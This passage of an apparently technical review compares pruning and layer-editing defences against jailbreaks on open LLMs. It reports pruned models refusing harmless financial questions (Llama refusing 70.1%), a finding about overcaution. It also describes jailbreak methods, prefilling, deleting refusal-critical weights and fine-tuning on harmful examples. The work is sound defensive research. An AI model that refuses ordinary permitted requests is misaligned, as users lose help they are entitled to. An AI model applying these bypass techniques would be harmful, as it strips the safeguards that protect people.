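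Si and colleagues argue that pruning offers a better balance than the alternatives. It refuses fewer harmless prompts than goal prioritisation, but goal prioritisation produced no unsafe answers and scored slightly higher on MT-Bench. The comparison with circuit breakers is harder to interpret. Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers raised Mistral's refusals of ordinary user requests only from 2.0% to 3.4%. Both results could be right, because those requests were less provocative than the JailbreakBench prompts. Even so, the 100% refusal rate that Si and colleagues report for circuit breakers is surprising, because Zou and colleagues had trained the model to keep its original behaviour on harmless questions that sound harmful.

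### Old attacks or new ones?

Jailbreak attacks also worked less often after pruning. Attack success on Mistral-7B was as follows:

| Attack | No defence | Circuit breakers | Goal prioritisation | Beam pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.2% | 14.0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| AutoDAN | 45.7% | 0% | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| PAIR | 54.0% | 55.7% | 8.33% | 21.8% |
| TAP | 51.2% | 6.7% | 4.33% | 13.5% |

Pruning reduced the success of every attack by at least half, but PAIR still worked on the pruned model about as often as plain harmful requests had worked on the original. Goal prioritisation did better than pruning against every attack except AutoDAN. Pruning did better than circuit breakers only against PAIR. Zou and colleagues had found that circuit breakers cut PAIR's success on the same model from 69.5% to 23.3%, so pruning's advantage over circuit breakers may depend on how the researchers ran the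 attack.

The four attacks were probably not adaptive. The appendix on attack settings lists the original Mistral-7B as the target of all four and doesn't mention rerunning any of them on the pruned model. Si and colleagues most likely prepared the prompts on the original model and then tried them on the defended ones. GCG suffixes found on the original model may not transfer to a pruned one, as in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. Trying the same suffixes on a randomly pruned model would show how much of the fall from 53.2% to 17.5% is due to this failure to transfer.

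PAIR and TAP should carry over better because they produce readable prompts. But in these tests Mistral-7B itself wrote the attack prompts and judged whether they had worked, and a 7B model from 2023 is a weak attacker.

A defence's first evaluation can greatly overstate its strength, as happened with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues tested them against an attack that adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt directly instead of choosing words. It succeeded only 15.7% of the time on Mistral with circuit breakers and 9.6% on Llama 3. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and reached a 100% success rate. Such attacks require access to the model's internals.

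### The first token of an unsafe answer

Si and colleagues also compared the loss of the original and pruned models token by token. The two models' losses were nearly identical on harmful prompts. On unsafe answers, the pruned model's loss was much higher at the first token and also higher at some later words, such as "nitroglycerin". Its loss was lower on refusals. Pruning therefore made the model less likely to begin an unsafe answer and more likely to begin a refusal.

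They take the nearly identical loss on prompts as evidence that the pruned model recognises unsafe requests as well as before. But this loss only measures how well a model predicts the words of a request, so it could stay the same even if the model became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The rise in over-refusal suggests that the pruned model may have become worse at this.

The change at the first token is the more important finding because it resembles the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues described. If pruning mainly affects the opening of an answer, it has strengthened the model's tendency to refuse but left much of its ability to write harmful answers in place, which is different from removing an unsafe subnetwork. The higher loss on words like "nitroglycerin" suggests some effect later in the answer, but the paper doesn't measure its average size.

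Si and colleagues did not try prefilling, which would test this directly. In tests by Zou and colleagues, circuit breakers reduced the success rate of prefilling on Mistral from 95.0% to 4.9%. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a training method that made unsafe words less likely throughout the answer also improved resistance to prefilling. Its effect between tokens 20 and 100 was 2.7 times as strong as that of standard DPO.

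### Which components the search removed

The final version of Mistral-7B was missing weights from 27 components. Eighteen were attention output matrices, which combine the results of a layer's attention heads, and nine were the second matrices of MLPs, which turn neuron activity into the MLP's output. In the two larger Mistral models, the search also chose only these two types, and about two-thirds of the components were again attention output matrices.

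These numbers don't obviously add up to 3% of the model. An attention output matrix in Mistral-7B has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, and the second MLP matrix has 14,336 × 4,096. Deleting 10% of each chosen component once would remove

$$0.1 \times (18 \times 16.8 + 9 \times 58.7) \approx 83 \text{ million weights}$$

or about 1.1% of the model's 7.24 billion. The search may have pruned some components more than once, or the researchers may have selected a version from before the 3% limit.

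Si and colleagues infer that these components play a significant role in unsafe behaviour, but the scoring method could also explain their high scores. The other matrices in a layer take the model's general internal state as input, in which each number carries a mixture of information. Attention outputs and second MLP matrices take more specialised signals from individual heads and neurons, many of which respond only to particular content. Some of these signals are bound to differ sharply between any two sets of texts, and the method gives high totals to components with such outliers. The same components might also score highest in a comparison of recipes with football reports, which would be an easy control to run.

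This finding and work on refusal point to different matrices, but the neurons involved could be in the same place, with some active during unsafe answers and others supporting refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko cite several studies that found safety-critical neurons mainly in the gate and up projections, the matrices that compute the activity of an MLP's neurons. The outputs of those matrices are multiplied together to form the inputs of the second MLP matrix. Deleting all the second matrix's weights on one input therefore disconnects a neuron, as does deleting the weights that compute that neuron's activity.

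### Larger, compressed and vision-language models

Si and colleagues repeated beam pruning on seven other models, mostly with the same settings. Each cell gives the figure before and after pruning:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (about 23B) | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
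| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.83% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 17.1% → 1.96% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 8.00% → 0.67% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67% → 1.00% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B-SimPO | 20.2% → 3.67% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Unsafe answers became much rarer in all seven models, which is strong evidence that the effect isn't limited to Mistral-7B. But utility also fell in all seven, by between 0.43 and 1.48 points, and over-refusal rose in six. The exception was a version of Llama 3 that further fine-tuning had made less safe. After pruning, it refused far fewer harmless prompts but lost the most utility. The paper does not explain why it behaved differently.

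MM-SafetyBench, the safety test used for LLaVA, includes harmful requests that use pictures. Although the pruning was calibrated on text and changed only the language part of the model, it also reduced unsafe answers to these image-based requests.

They also ran the four jailbreak attacks on the Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Attack success fell in all twelve cases, though by very different amounts. On Llama, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 65.5% to 10.2%, but PAIR's fell only from 68.2% to 43.0%. On Qwen, GCG still succeeded a quarter of the time.

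All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the paper describes the Qwen and Gemma models as having weak safety training. A model that already refuses most harmful requests would benefit less, and might give too few unsafe answers for the first step to work.

Circuit breakers didn't reduce unsafe answers from the two larger Mistral models. The rate stayed at 24.3% for Nemo and rose from 15.8% to 17.2% for Small. Si and colleagues present this as a failure to generalise. For Mistral-7B, they used the version that Zou and colleagues released, but they don't describe how they set up circuit breakers for the larger models. The method may have had no effect there just because the training settings didn't suit those models.

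### Memory, time and hidden costs

The method's main practical attraction is that it needs no gradients. These are the costs Si and colleagues report for the smallest and largest Mistral models:

| Model and method | Peak memory | Time to apply | Response latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no defence | – | – | 35.0 ms |
| Greedy pruning | 18 GB | 455 s | 34.7 ms |
| Beam pruning | 18 GB | 2,457 s | 34.9 ms |
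| Circuit breakers | 36 GB | 1,200 s | 34.5 ms |
| Goal prioritisation | – | – | 81.4 ms |
| Mistral-Small, no defence | – | – | 70.4 ms |
| Beam pruning | 48 GB | 16,722 s | 69.9 ms |
| Circuit breakers | 65 GB | 2,040 s | 70.0 ms |
| Goal prioritisation | – | – | 231.5 ms |

Setting the pruned weights to zero doesn't change how long the model takes to respond, whereas goal prioritisation adds 775 tokens to every prompt and more than doubles the latency. (The paper's main results table gives higher latencies for Mistral-7B, but they match the measurements for Mistral-Small.)

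Greedy pruning takes less than eight minutes on Mistral-7B. Beam search takes about 41 minutes, twice as long as training circuit breakers, and on Mistral-Small it takes over four and a half hours, eight times as long. On Mistral-7B, beam search did only slightly better than greedy pruning. It left seven unsafe answers out of 600, compared with ten for greedy pruning, with the same over-refusal and an MT-Bench score only 0.17 points higher.

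The memory advantage is less certain. The paper lists 36 GB for circuit breakers in its cost comparison but 18 GB, the same as for pruning, in its main results. The 18 GB for pruning also can't cover the whole procedure the paper describes. At the usual 16-bit precision, Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, takes up about 24 GB, and Gemma 3 27B, which grades usefulness, about 54 GB. Someone with a single 24 GB graphics card could run the pruning step, but would have to label and grade the answers on another machine or use smaller or compressed judges.

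## Removing the few weights that support harmful answers

Si and colleagues ranked weights by how strongly their inputs are active during unsafe answers, which doesn't show whether a weight helps to produce those answers. Orgad and colleagues estimated that effect with gradients. Their method, B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning), deletes only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights. For a model with eight billion weights, that is

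$$8\times10^9 \times 0.000005 = 40{,}000 \quad\text{to}\quad 8\times10^9 \times 0.00001 = 80{,}000$$

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* aimed to prune at least 3% of Mistral-7B's weights, or about 217 million. B-TAP deleted far fewer weights and made Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models much less able to give harmful answers, even when the researchers forced them to start complying. The deletion also made the models more likely to refuse some harmless questions.

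### Scoring harmful and ordinary answers

Scoring weights on harmful answers requires a model that will write them. The researchers therefore jailbroke each model by deleting its refusal-critical weights, as Wei and colleagues had done, and collected its answers to AdvBench requests. They used 412 answers for scoring and kept 100 requests for validation. For ordinary answers, they used 412 examples from Alpaca, excluding safety-related ones. A set of 128 worked less well, and larger sets made no meaningful difference.

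They left out the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply, because the scores worked much better without them. They suspect that, with the markers included, the scores highlight weights that process the structure of a chat and have little to do with harm.

B-TAP gives each weight a SNIP score on both sets of answers, but keeps the sign of the score only for the harmful answers. It can then delete the weights that support harmful answers, which have negative scores, and keep the weights that suppress them, which have positive scores.

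The researchers checked this by deleting the weights with the most positive scores. Llama's refusals of plain harmful requests fell from 85% to 6%, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 100% to 4%. Deleting weights from opposite ends of the ranking therefore has opposite effects, which is good evidence that the sign is meaningful. Disabling refusal this way also took about 2,600 times fewer deletions than Wei and colleagues' method.

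For ordinary answers, the researchers used absolute values to protect every weight with a strong influence in either direction. They also considered the sign less reliable here because it is more sensitive to noise. In their tests, signed scores for deletion and absolute scores for protection gave the best balance between safety and usefulness.

### Choosing the two cut-offs

The set difference has two cut-offs, $q$ for harmful answers and $p$ for ordinary ones, and the researchers tried many pairs of values on the validation requests. Among the pairs that brought the harmfulness score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. If no pair got below 0.1, they chose the least harmful one that kept at least 95% of the original accuracy. The final settings, converted here into approximate counts, were:

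| Model | Candidates for deletion ($q$) | Protected weights ($p$) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.004% (320,000) | 0.07% (5.6 million) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.001% (150,000) | 0.01% (1.5 million) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0007% (230,000) | 0.007% (2.3 million) |

Llama had about 320,000 candidates, but the reported range implies that B-TAP deleted at most 80,000 of them, so it must have protected at least three-quarters. Most of the weights that matter most for Llama's harmful answers seem to matter a great deal for its ordinary answers too, and B-TAP deletes only the rest.

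The deleted weights also cannot produce harmful text on their own. Orgad and colleagues point out that keeping only these weights and zeroing the rest destroys the model. Harmful answers depend on both these weights and the ones the model needs to write any text.

Other researchers have since deleted fewer weights. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* applies a similar method to sycophancy and deletes exactly 1,000 weights each time.

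The scoring step needs more memory than Wanda because it uses gradients. At 16-bit precision, the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB and their gradients another 16 GB, before counting the memory for the model's internal signals. For the 32B model, weights and gradients together take up about 130 GB. The search for cut-offs adds computation because the model must generate a new set of answers for each pair of values, though it still involves no training.

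### Harmfulness before and after pruning

The main test used 150 requests from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests that the researchers had not used for scoring. The requests covered malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. StrongREJECT, an automated classifier, rated each answer from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (full and specific compliance).

Orgad and colleagues tested pruning against eight jailbreaks. They focused on prefilling, deleting the refusal-critical weights (which they call refusal ablation), and combining the two. Pruning had a similar effect against the other five, which also bypass refusal without training the model on harmful answers.

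A separate set of tests compared many cut-offs. This table gives the largest drop in StrongREJECT score that cost no more than five percentage points of TriviaQA accuracy:

| Model | Prefilling | Prefilling with refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 → 0.05 | 0.79 → 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 → 0.01 | 0.64 → 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.21 → 0.01 | 0.66 → 0.06 |

The second column is the most useful for understanding what pruning did. With prefilling alone, a model can still refuse after a few words, and the pruned models often did. Refusal ablation largely prevents this. With it, the pruned models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, but their answers to trivia questions stayed as coherent as before pruning.

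These figures are probably too favourable. They show the best of many settings, and their starting scores suggest that the prompts were AdvBench requests like those used to find the weights. On the 150 HEx-PHI requests, with the final settings and the same combined attack, the pruned models scored 0.35 (Llama), 0.13 (Qwen2.5-14B) and 0.46 (Qwen2.5-32B). Pruning cut Llama's score by about half, from 0.67. For the unpruned Qwen models, the available scores on these requests are 0.67 (14B) and 0.66 (32B), with refusal ablation alone. By that rough comparison, the score fell by four-fifths for the 14B model and by less than a third for the 32B model.

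A score of 0.46 means the largest model could still give a good deal of harmful help. But the combined attack is an extreme test because it involves deleting more weights, which only someone who holds them can do. The results for prefilling and ordinary jailbreak prompts are more relevant to a provider that keeps its weights private.

### Lost usefulness and refused questions

The researchers tested usefulness on 17 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Most scores changed little. These are some of the results for two of the models:

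| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |
| Six language tasks | 63% → 58% | 66% → 62% |
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |

The cut-off rule limited the loss on TriviaQA, so the language tasks are a fairer check. Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tasks. Llama lost a fifth of its advantage over guessing, and Qwen2.5-14B lost a seventh. These losses are modest, but surprisingly large for removing one weight in a hundred thousand.

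Instruction following declined the most. The researchers read the answers and found that the pruned models had become more cautious and tended to refuse too much. They then tested this on harmless requests for financial advice, a subject where models also learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading.

After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of the harmless financial questions, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14B model began 73.0% of its answers with an apology and the 32B model 45.9%. Neither had apologised at all before pruning. Llama's refusal rate would make it useless for a bank, and none of the general benchmarks would have revealed the problem.

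Orgad and colleagues regard B-TAP as a way to understand models, not as a defence ready for deployment. They chose cut-offs that would show whether harmful answers depend on separate weights, and did not try to minimise harm.

### Three control experiments

The researchers tested whether deleting any 80,000 weights would disrupt harmful answers. They deleted random weights whose sizes matched those of the chosen ones, and this did not reproduce the effect.

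They also kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the next group in the ranking. This didn't reproduce the full effect either, but an earlier version of the paper reports that it did reduce harmful answers. Compared with deleting the top group, it reduced Llama's usefulness more and left much more of the harmful ability in the Qwen models. The importance of the weights therefore seems to decline along the ranking without a sharp boundary.

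The third control tested whether B-TAP can cut out any given ability. The researchers collected the models' answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions and used the same procedure to remove factual knowledge. In all three models, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in step with factual accuracy. Pruning to remove harmful answers, by contrast, reduced them sharply before it did much damage to factual accuracy.

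This shows that the method doesn't separate every ability, but factual knowledge is a very broad target, and harmful instructions depend on it. A closer comparison would be a narrow, harmless kind of writing, such as recipes or legal letters. If B-TAP could remove those just as cleanly, its success with harmful answers would be less remarkable. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may be separable too.

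### Transfer between types of harm

A defender can't collect examples of every kind of harm, so it matters whether the weights found using one kind of harm also support others. The researchers scored weights on one category of harmful answers and tested the pruned model on another. They first removed requests that belonged to both categories. For example, when they pruned for malware and tested on privacy violations, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. A language model first sorted the requests, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

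Pruning the weights for one category of harmful answers substantially reduced harmful answers in almost every other category, even when attacks combined prefilling with refusal ablation. The weights found from answers about malware also supported hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

The chosen weights overlapped as well. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights two sets share by the number that appear in either:

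$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of 100 weights with 20 in common would have an overlap score of 20/180, or 0.11. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while those for harmful answers and TriviaQA answers had close to zero overlap. B-TAP may cause part of this difference, because it excludes the weights that matter most for ordinary answers before the comparison. The behavioural results don't have this problem and are more persuasive.

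The function of the shared weights is less clear. They could support harmful content itself, or compliance with any request that resembles those the model has learned to refuse. The second possibility would explain why pruning affected harmless financial questions. Both possibilities predict the same transfer between categories.

The sharing is also limited. Orgad and colleagues applied B-TAP to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave more widely. They found that deleting the weights for harmful answers reduced this misalignment only occasionally.

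### How alignment training affects the result

Orgad and colleagues propose that safety training concentrates the ability to write harmful answers into fewer weights, which makes it easier to remove. They call this mechanistic compression. To test the idea, they pruned models from different stages of training and compared how much harm they could remove for a given loss of accuracy. OLMo 3 was particularly useful because its developers have released versions from each stage. The table shows the largest reduction in StrongREJECT score for a loss of at most five points on TriviaQA:

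| Model | Prefilling | Prefilling with refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 47.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, base | 18.3% | – |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, instruct | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 37.1% | – |
| after further pretraining | 46.4% | – |
| after training on long texts | 70.4% | – |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
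| after direct preference optimisation | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

Under prefilling, OLMo became easier to prune at each training stage. Comparison with refusal ablation suggests that after supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more, since most of the benefit disappeared when refusal was ablated. After direct preference optimisation, most of the benefit remained even without refusals. The researchers conclude that training first adds a gate that refuses harmful requests and later changes how the model produces harmful answers.

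The size of this second change depends on how much accuracy the model is allowed to lose. An earlier version of the paper set the limit at 10% of each model's original accuracy, which for OLMo is about 4.4 points instead of five. Under that stricter limit, the reductions with refusal ablation were similar across the three stages: 29.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 36.6% after direct preference optimisation and 29.3% after reinforcement learning. With a limit of 20%, or about nine points, they were 40.2%, 94.0% and 95.6%. The later models do seem easier to prune cleanly, but only if the limit allows them to lose more than a tenth of their original accuracy.

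The Qwen results fit the theory less well. Pruning the 14B and 32B base models reduced harm by more than 93% under prefilling, almost as much as pruning the instruct versions. Orgad and colleagues note that these base models already refused 48% and 40% of the prefilled requests, and suggest that the models' pretraining data contained examples of refusals. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the Qwen results don't allow a clean comparison between models with and without safety training.

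They also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of safety training from the effect of more training in general. Each stage of OLMo's training changes much besides safety. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same preference data, with the safety examples removed from one.

The results also depended on model size. Among the Qwen2.5 instruct models, the researchers couldn't separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5B parameters, and at 7B they could do so only with a significant loss of that ability. The 14B and 32B models gave the best trade-offs. If this trend continues at larger sizes, pruning may suit current frontier models better than the small ones in most of these experiments, though the 32B model's score of 0.46 on the HEx-PHI requests is a reason for caution.

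### Producing harm and understanding it

A model that moderates content has to recognise harmful requests and explain what is wrong with them. Orgad and colleagues tested whether these abilities survive pruning. They asked the models to classify harmful requests and harmless counterparts as harmful or harmless. They also asked the models to analyse why the harmful requests were harmful.

Pruned models often refused these tasks as well, so the researchers supplied a suitable opening for the answer and measured what followed. The first four rows of the table come from prefilled answers, while the last two give refusal rates without prefilling:

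| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Refused to explain | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |
| Refused to judge | 2% → 18% | 0% → 91% |

The pruned models lost nearly all their ability to write harmful answers and kept most of their ability to explain and recognise harm. This is strong evidence that these abilities depend on partly different weights. The weights that mattered most for each ability also hardly overlapped, with Jaccard indices below 0.033.

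But pruning damaged the models' understanding of harm. Pruned Llama labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, which may have contributed to its refusal of harmless financial questions. Without prefilling, neither pruned model would explain what was wrong with a harmful request, so anyone using one as a content moderator would have to supply the start of every answer.

The near-universal refusals are consistent with the idea that refusal acts as a gate in front of a model's other abilities. Deleting the weights that support harmful answers appears to make the model refuse more often, even when a question about a harmful subject is legitimate.

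The gate is also confined to a fairly small part of the model. The researchers searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which deleting the refusal-critical weights disabled refusal as effectively as deleting them everywhere. The run was five of 32 layers in Llama, six of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B and seven of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B.

The weights that support harmful answers are few but widely scattered, so editing only a handful of layers would probably miss many of them. In Llama, deleting these weights in layers 2 to 17 worked as well as deleting all of them, but deleting them in any run of eight layers that the researchers tried did not bring the score below 0.61, compared with 0.67 before pruning. In the Qwen models, even deleting them in half the layers was not enough.

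### Training on harmful examples after pruning

B-TAP removes weights that support harmful answers but leaves the knowledge behind those answers, so further training might teach the model to produce them through other weights. The researchers fine-tuned the original and pruned models on 30 harmful examples hand-picked from a collection published by Anthropic. They chose the learning rate that made the models most harmful on the validation requests.

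The pruned models recovered much of their ability to produce answers that StrongREJECT scored as harmful. The researchers read these answers and found that many had the format of a harmful reply but little usable content. When asked to develop a tool that writes fake business reviews, the original Llama listed the features of a working system, while the pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored the original model's answer 0.95 and the pruned model's 0.81.

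In another example, the prompt asked for a poem praising genocide. The original model wrote one and the pruned model condemned the Holocaust, but StrongREJECT gave the condemnation the higher harmfulness score (0.47 against 0.36). This is an obvious error, and all harmfulness figures from this classifier are approximate.

The researchers therefore used a second judge, the language model Command A, to rate from 1 to 10 how useful each answer would be to a malicious person. They told it to ignore anything already in the prefilled opening. After fine-tuning and with prefilling, all three original models had a median score of 9. The pruned models scored lower overall, with many more scores between 1 and 4.

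Recovery was therefore incomplete, but an attack with 30 examples is small. When other researchers froze refusal-critical weights or layers, the protection withstood about ten harmful examples but failed with more. B-TAP leaves all the weights free to change, including those it has set to zero, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to withstand hundreds of examples.

### Why the two Mistral results differ

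B-TAP did poorly on Mistral-7B-Instruct when refusal was bypassed. It cut harmfulness by 12.2% with a five-point loss of accuracy, and by 52.8% with a 20-point loss. Orgad and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's lack of explicit safety training. Yet Si and colleagues reduced the share of unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.17% in a model of the same name.

The results more likely differ because the two groups measured different things than because they used different versions of Mistral (v0.3 and v0.2 respectively). Si and colleagues left refusal working, so their figure falls whenever a model refuses more, even if it could still write the harmful answer. Their pruned Mistral did refuse far more often.

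B-TAP had much the same effect on Mistral when the researchers left refusal in place. Under prefilling, it reduced harmfulness by 65.5% with a five-point loss of accuracy and by 90.4% with a ten-point loss. At the five-point loss, the share of answers containing refusals or warnings rose from 40% to 83%. Both methods can therefore make Mistral look much safer, and most of B-TAP's improvement depends on refusal.

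This may not account for all of the earlier result. Si and colleagues deleted far more weights and chose them differently, and their pruned model also assigned lower probabilities to some later words in unsafe answers. Their pruning may have damaged Mistral's ability to write harmful answers as well as strengthening its refusals. Deleting the refusal-critical weights from their pruned model and repeating the harmful requests would show how much of that ability was left.

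## Rewriting selected layers instead of deleting weights

Deleting a weight removes its contribution without replacing it, which may be why some models pruned with B-TAP produced incoherent text once refusal had been disabled. Other researchers also look for a small part of the model to change, but they give its weights new values chosen to produce a particular response, usually a refusal. Most of these methods involve some training.

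### LED: finding layers by removing them

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced LED, an early method of this kind, in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*. They first removed runs of consecutive layers, up to half the model, and tested whether the model still refused harmful requests from AdvBench. Whenever a removal turned a refusal into a harmful answer, they gave every layer in that run a point. The highest-scoring layers, which they call safety layers, were layers 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B and 4 to 6 in Llama 2 Chat 7B. Safety layers are a coarser counterpart of refusal-critical weights.

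Three of the researchers, Zhao, Li and Sun, later repeated the removal test on newer models. They found that for more than 91% of AdvBench requests, removing some run of layers made Llama 2, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B comply. They counted a request if any of the many removals worked, so removing a single fixed run would probably succeed less often.

The second step of LED looks for late layers that lean towards a harmful answer. It decodes each layer's internal state with the model's own output layer, as if the model ended there, and computes a target score:

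$$T = \frac{\text{value of the refusal token}}{\text{value of the top token}}$$

If a layer gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, its score is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. On plain harmful requests, the late layers of a 7B Llama model always scored 1. On jailbreak prompts, layers 26 to 30 scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so refusal was still a fairly strong candidate until just before the output. The last layer scored below 0.2.

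LED then trains the safety layers and three middle layers (13 to 15) on 200 harmful requests paired with safe responses. The training makes the safe response more likely in the decoded output of layers 29 to 31, where standard fine-tuning would consider only the final output. Zhao and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, using the same data. Attack success was as follows:

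| Attack | Mistral-7B, no defence | LoRA | LED | Llama 2, no defence | LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 64.8% | 32.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 100% | 34.2% | 10.9% | 43.3% | 0% |
| PAIR | 85.0% | 34.6% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 58.8% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer (evolved templates) | 100% | 39.6% | 13.4% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 100% | 71.0% | 13.1% | 8.7% | 0.9% |

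The 200 training pairs contained no jailbreak prompts, so the protection carried over from plain requests to five kinds of attack. But the paper's conclusion that LED needs no adversarial samples is too strong, because the researchers used 500 adversarial prompts to choose the target layers.

With LED, Mistral's MT-Bench score fell only from 7.26 to 7.08, and Llama 2's from 6.55 to 6.48. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, rebuilt LED from its published description, trained it on different requests, and found much larger drops. Vicuna-7B v1.5's score fell from 6.77 to 3.70, and Llama 2's from 6.89 to 5.80. Their version may differ from the original, but how much LED lowers the score clearly depends on how it is set up.

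### Does it matter which layer changes?

Zhao and colleagues also edited single layers of Mistral. Editing layer 4 cut PAIR's success rate from 85% to 12.3%, while editing layer 26 cut it only to 78.4%. They take this as confirmation that early layers are crucial for defence. But editing layer 13, which was not one of the safety layers, cut PAIR's success rate to 19.0% and lowered the MT-Bench score less than editing layer 4 did. Training can apparently build refusal into a layer that the model did not previously depend on for refusing.

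*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) found nearly the opposite pattern with a related method that edits one "toxic layer". In Mistral-7B v0.1, editing layer 32, the last layer, gave an average detoxification rate of 97%, compared with 68% for layer 1 and 77% for layer 15. The best layer to edit therefore seems to depend on the editing method as well as the model, and removing layers and observing the effects isn't enough to identify it.

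### Layer-AdvPatcher: exposing harmful answers and unlearning them

Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, choose which layers to edit by how strongly each favours affirmative words. Their method, Layer-AdvPatcher, decodes each layer's state on harmful prompts and adds up the probabilities of ten words such as "sure", "yes" and "happy". In Mistral-7B v0.3, this total jumped near the end of the model, and they edited layers 29 and 30. In Llama 2, it rose most sharply across layers 21 to 24, yet they edited layers 30 and 31.

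The method then trains the highest-scoring layer to give harmful answers, which makes a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. The researchers randomly dropped about 10% of the tokens from harmful prompts and collected the copy's answers, to get more varied examples of what the original might say. Finally, they trained the selected layers of the original model with three combined losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

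The first term makes the collected harmful answers less likely. The second trains the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated, harmless text, and the third keeps its predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

The paper's abstract reports lower harmfulness and lower attack success, but the results for Mistral point in different directions. This table gives a language model's harmfulness rating, from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate:

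| Test | Mistral, rating | Mistral, success | Llama 2, rating | Llama 2, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain requests | 3.14 → 2.43 | 5.8% → 7.7% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0% → 0% |
| HEx-PHI, plain requests | 3.00 → 2.59 | 17.2% → 23.8% | 1.18 → 1.17 | 0.7% → 1.4% |
| GCG | 3.88 → 3.22 | 41.3% → 58.7% | 2.00 → 1.82 | 14.4% → 13.5% |
| PAIR | 4.42 → 3.65 | 62.5% → 75.0% | 1.95 → 1.75 | 38.6% → 34.1% |
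| DeepInception | 4.22 → 4.26 | 100% → 98% | 3.10 → 3.26 | 62% → 70% |

(Another table in the paper swaps Mistral's GCG and PAIR results after the edit. The version here is probably right, because 58.65% is exactly 61 of the 104 GCG prompts.)

Mistral's answers became less harmful on average, but more of them counted as successful attacks. This could happen if the success rate counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, as some earlier tests did. Unlearning makes harmful text less likely and the second loss rewards irrelevant text, so the edited model may often reply with text that neither answers the request nor refuses it. Such replies would be safer than harmful answers, but they wouldn't work as refusals.

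The edit hardly changed usefulness. Mistral's average on Just-Eval, which rates answer quality, went from 4.54 to 4.53, and its MMLU score went from 49.3 to 49.7. The researchers also tried two attacks that disguise the request, one with Base64 encoding and one with digits in place of letters. Both worked every time on Mistral before and after the edit, and at least 92% of the time on the edited Llama 2.

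It isn't clear that more varied harmful examples help, either. A dataset ten times larger, with more varied openings, lowered attack success when the researchers edited layer 27 but raised it when they edited layer 28.

### SET: training 1% of the weights

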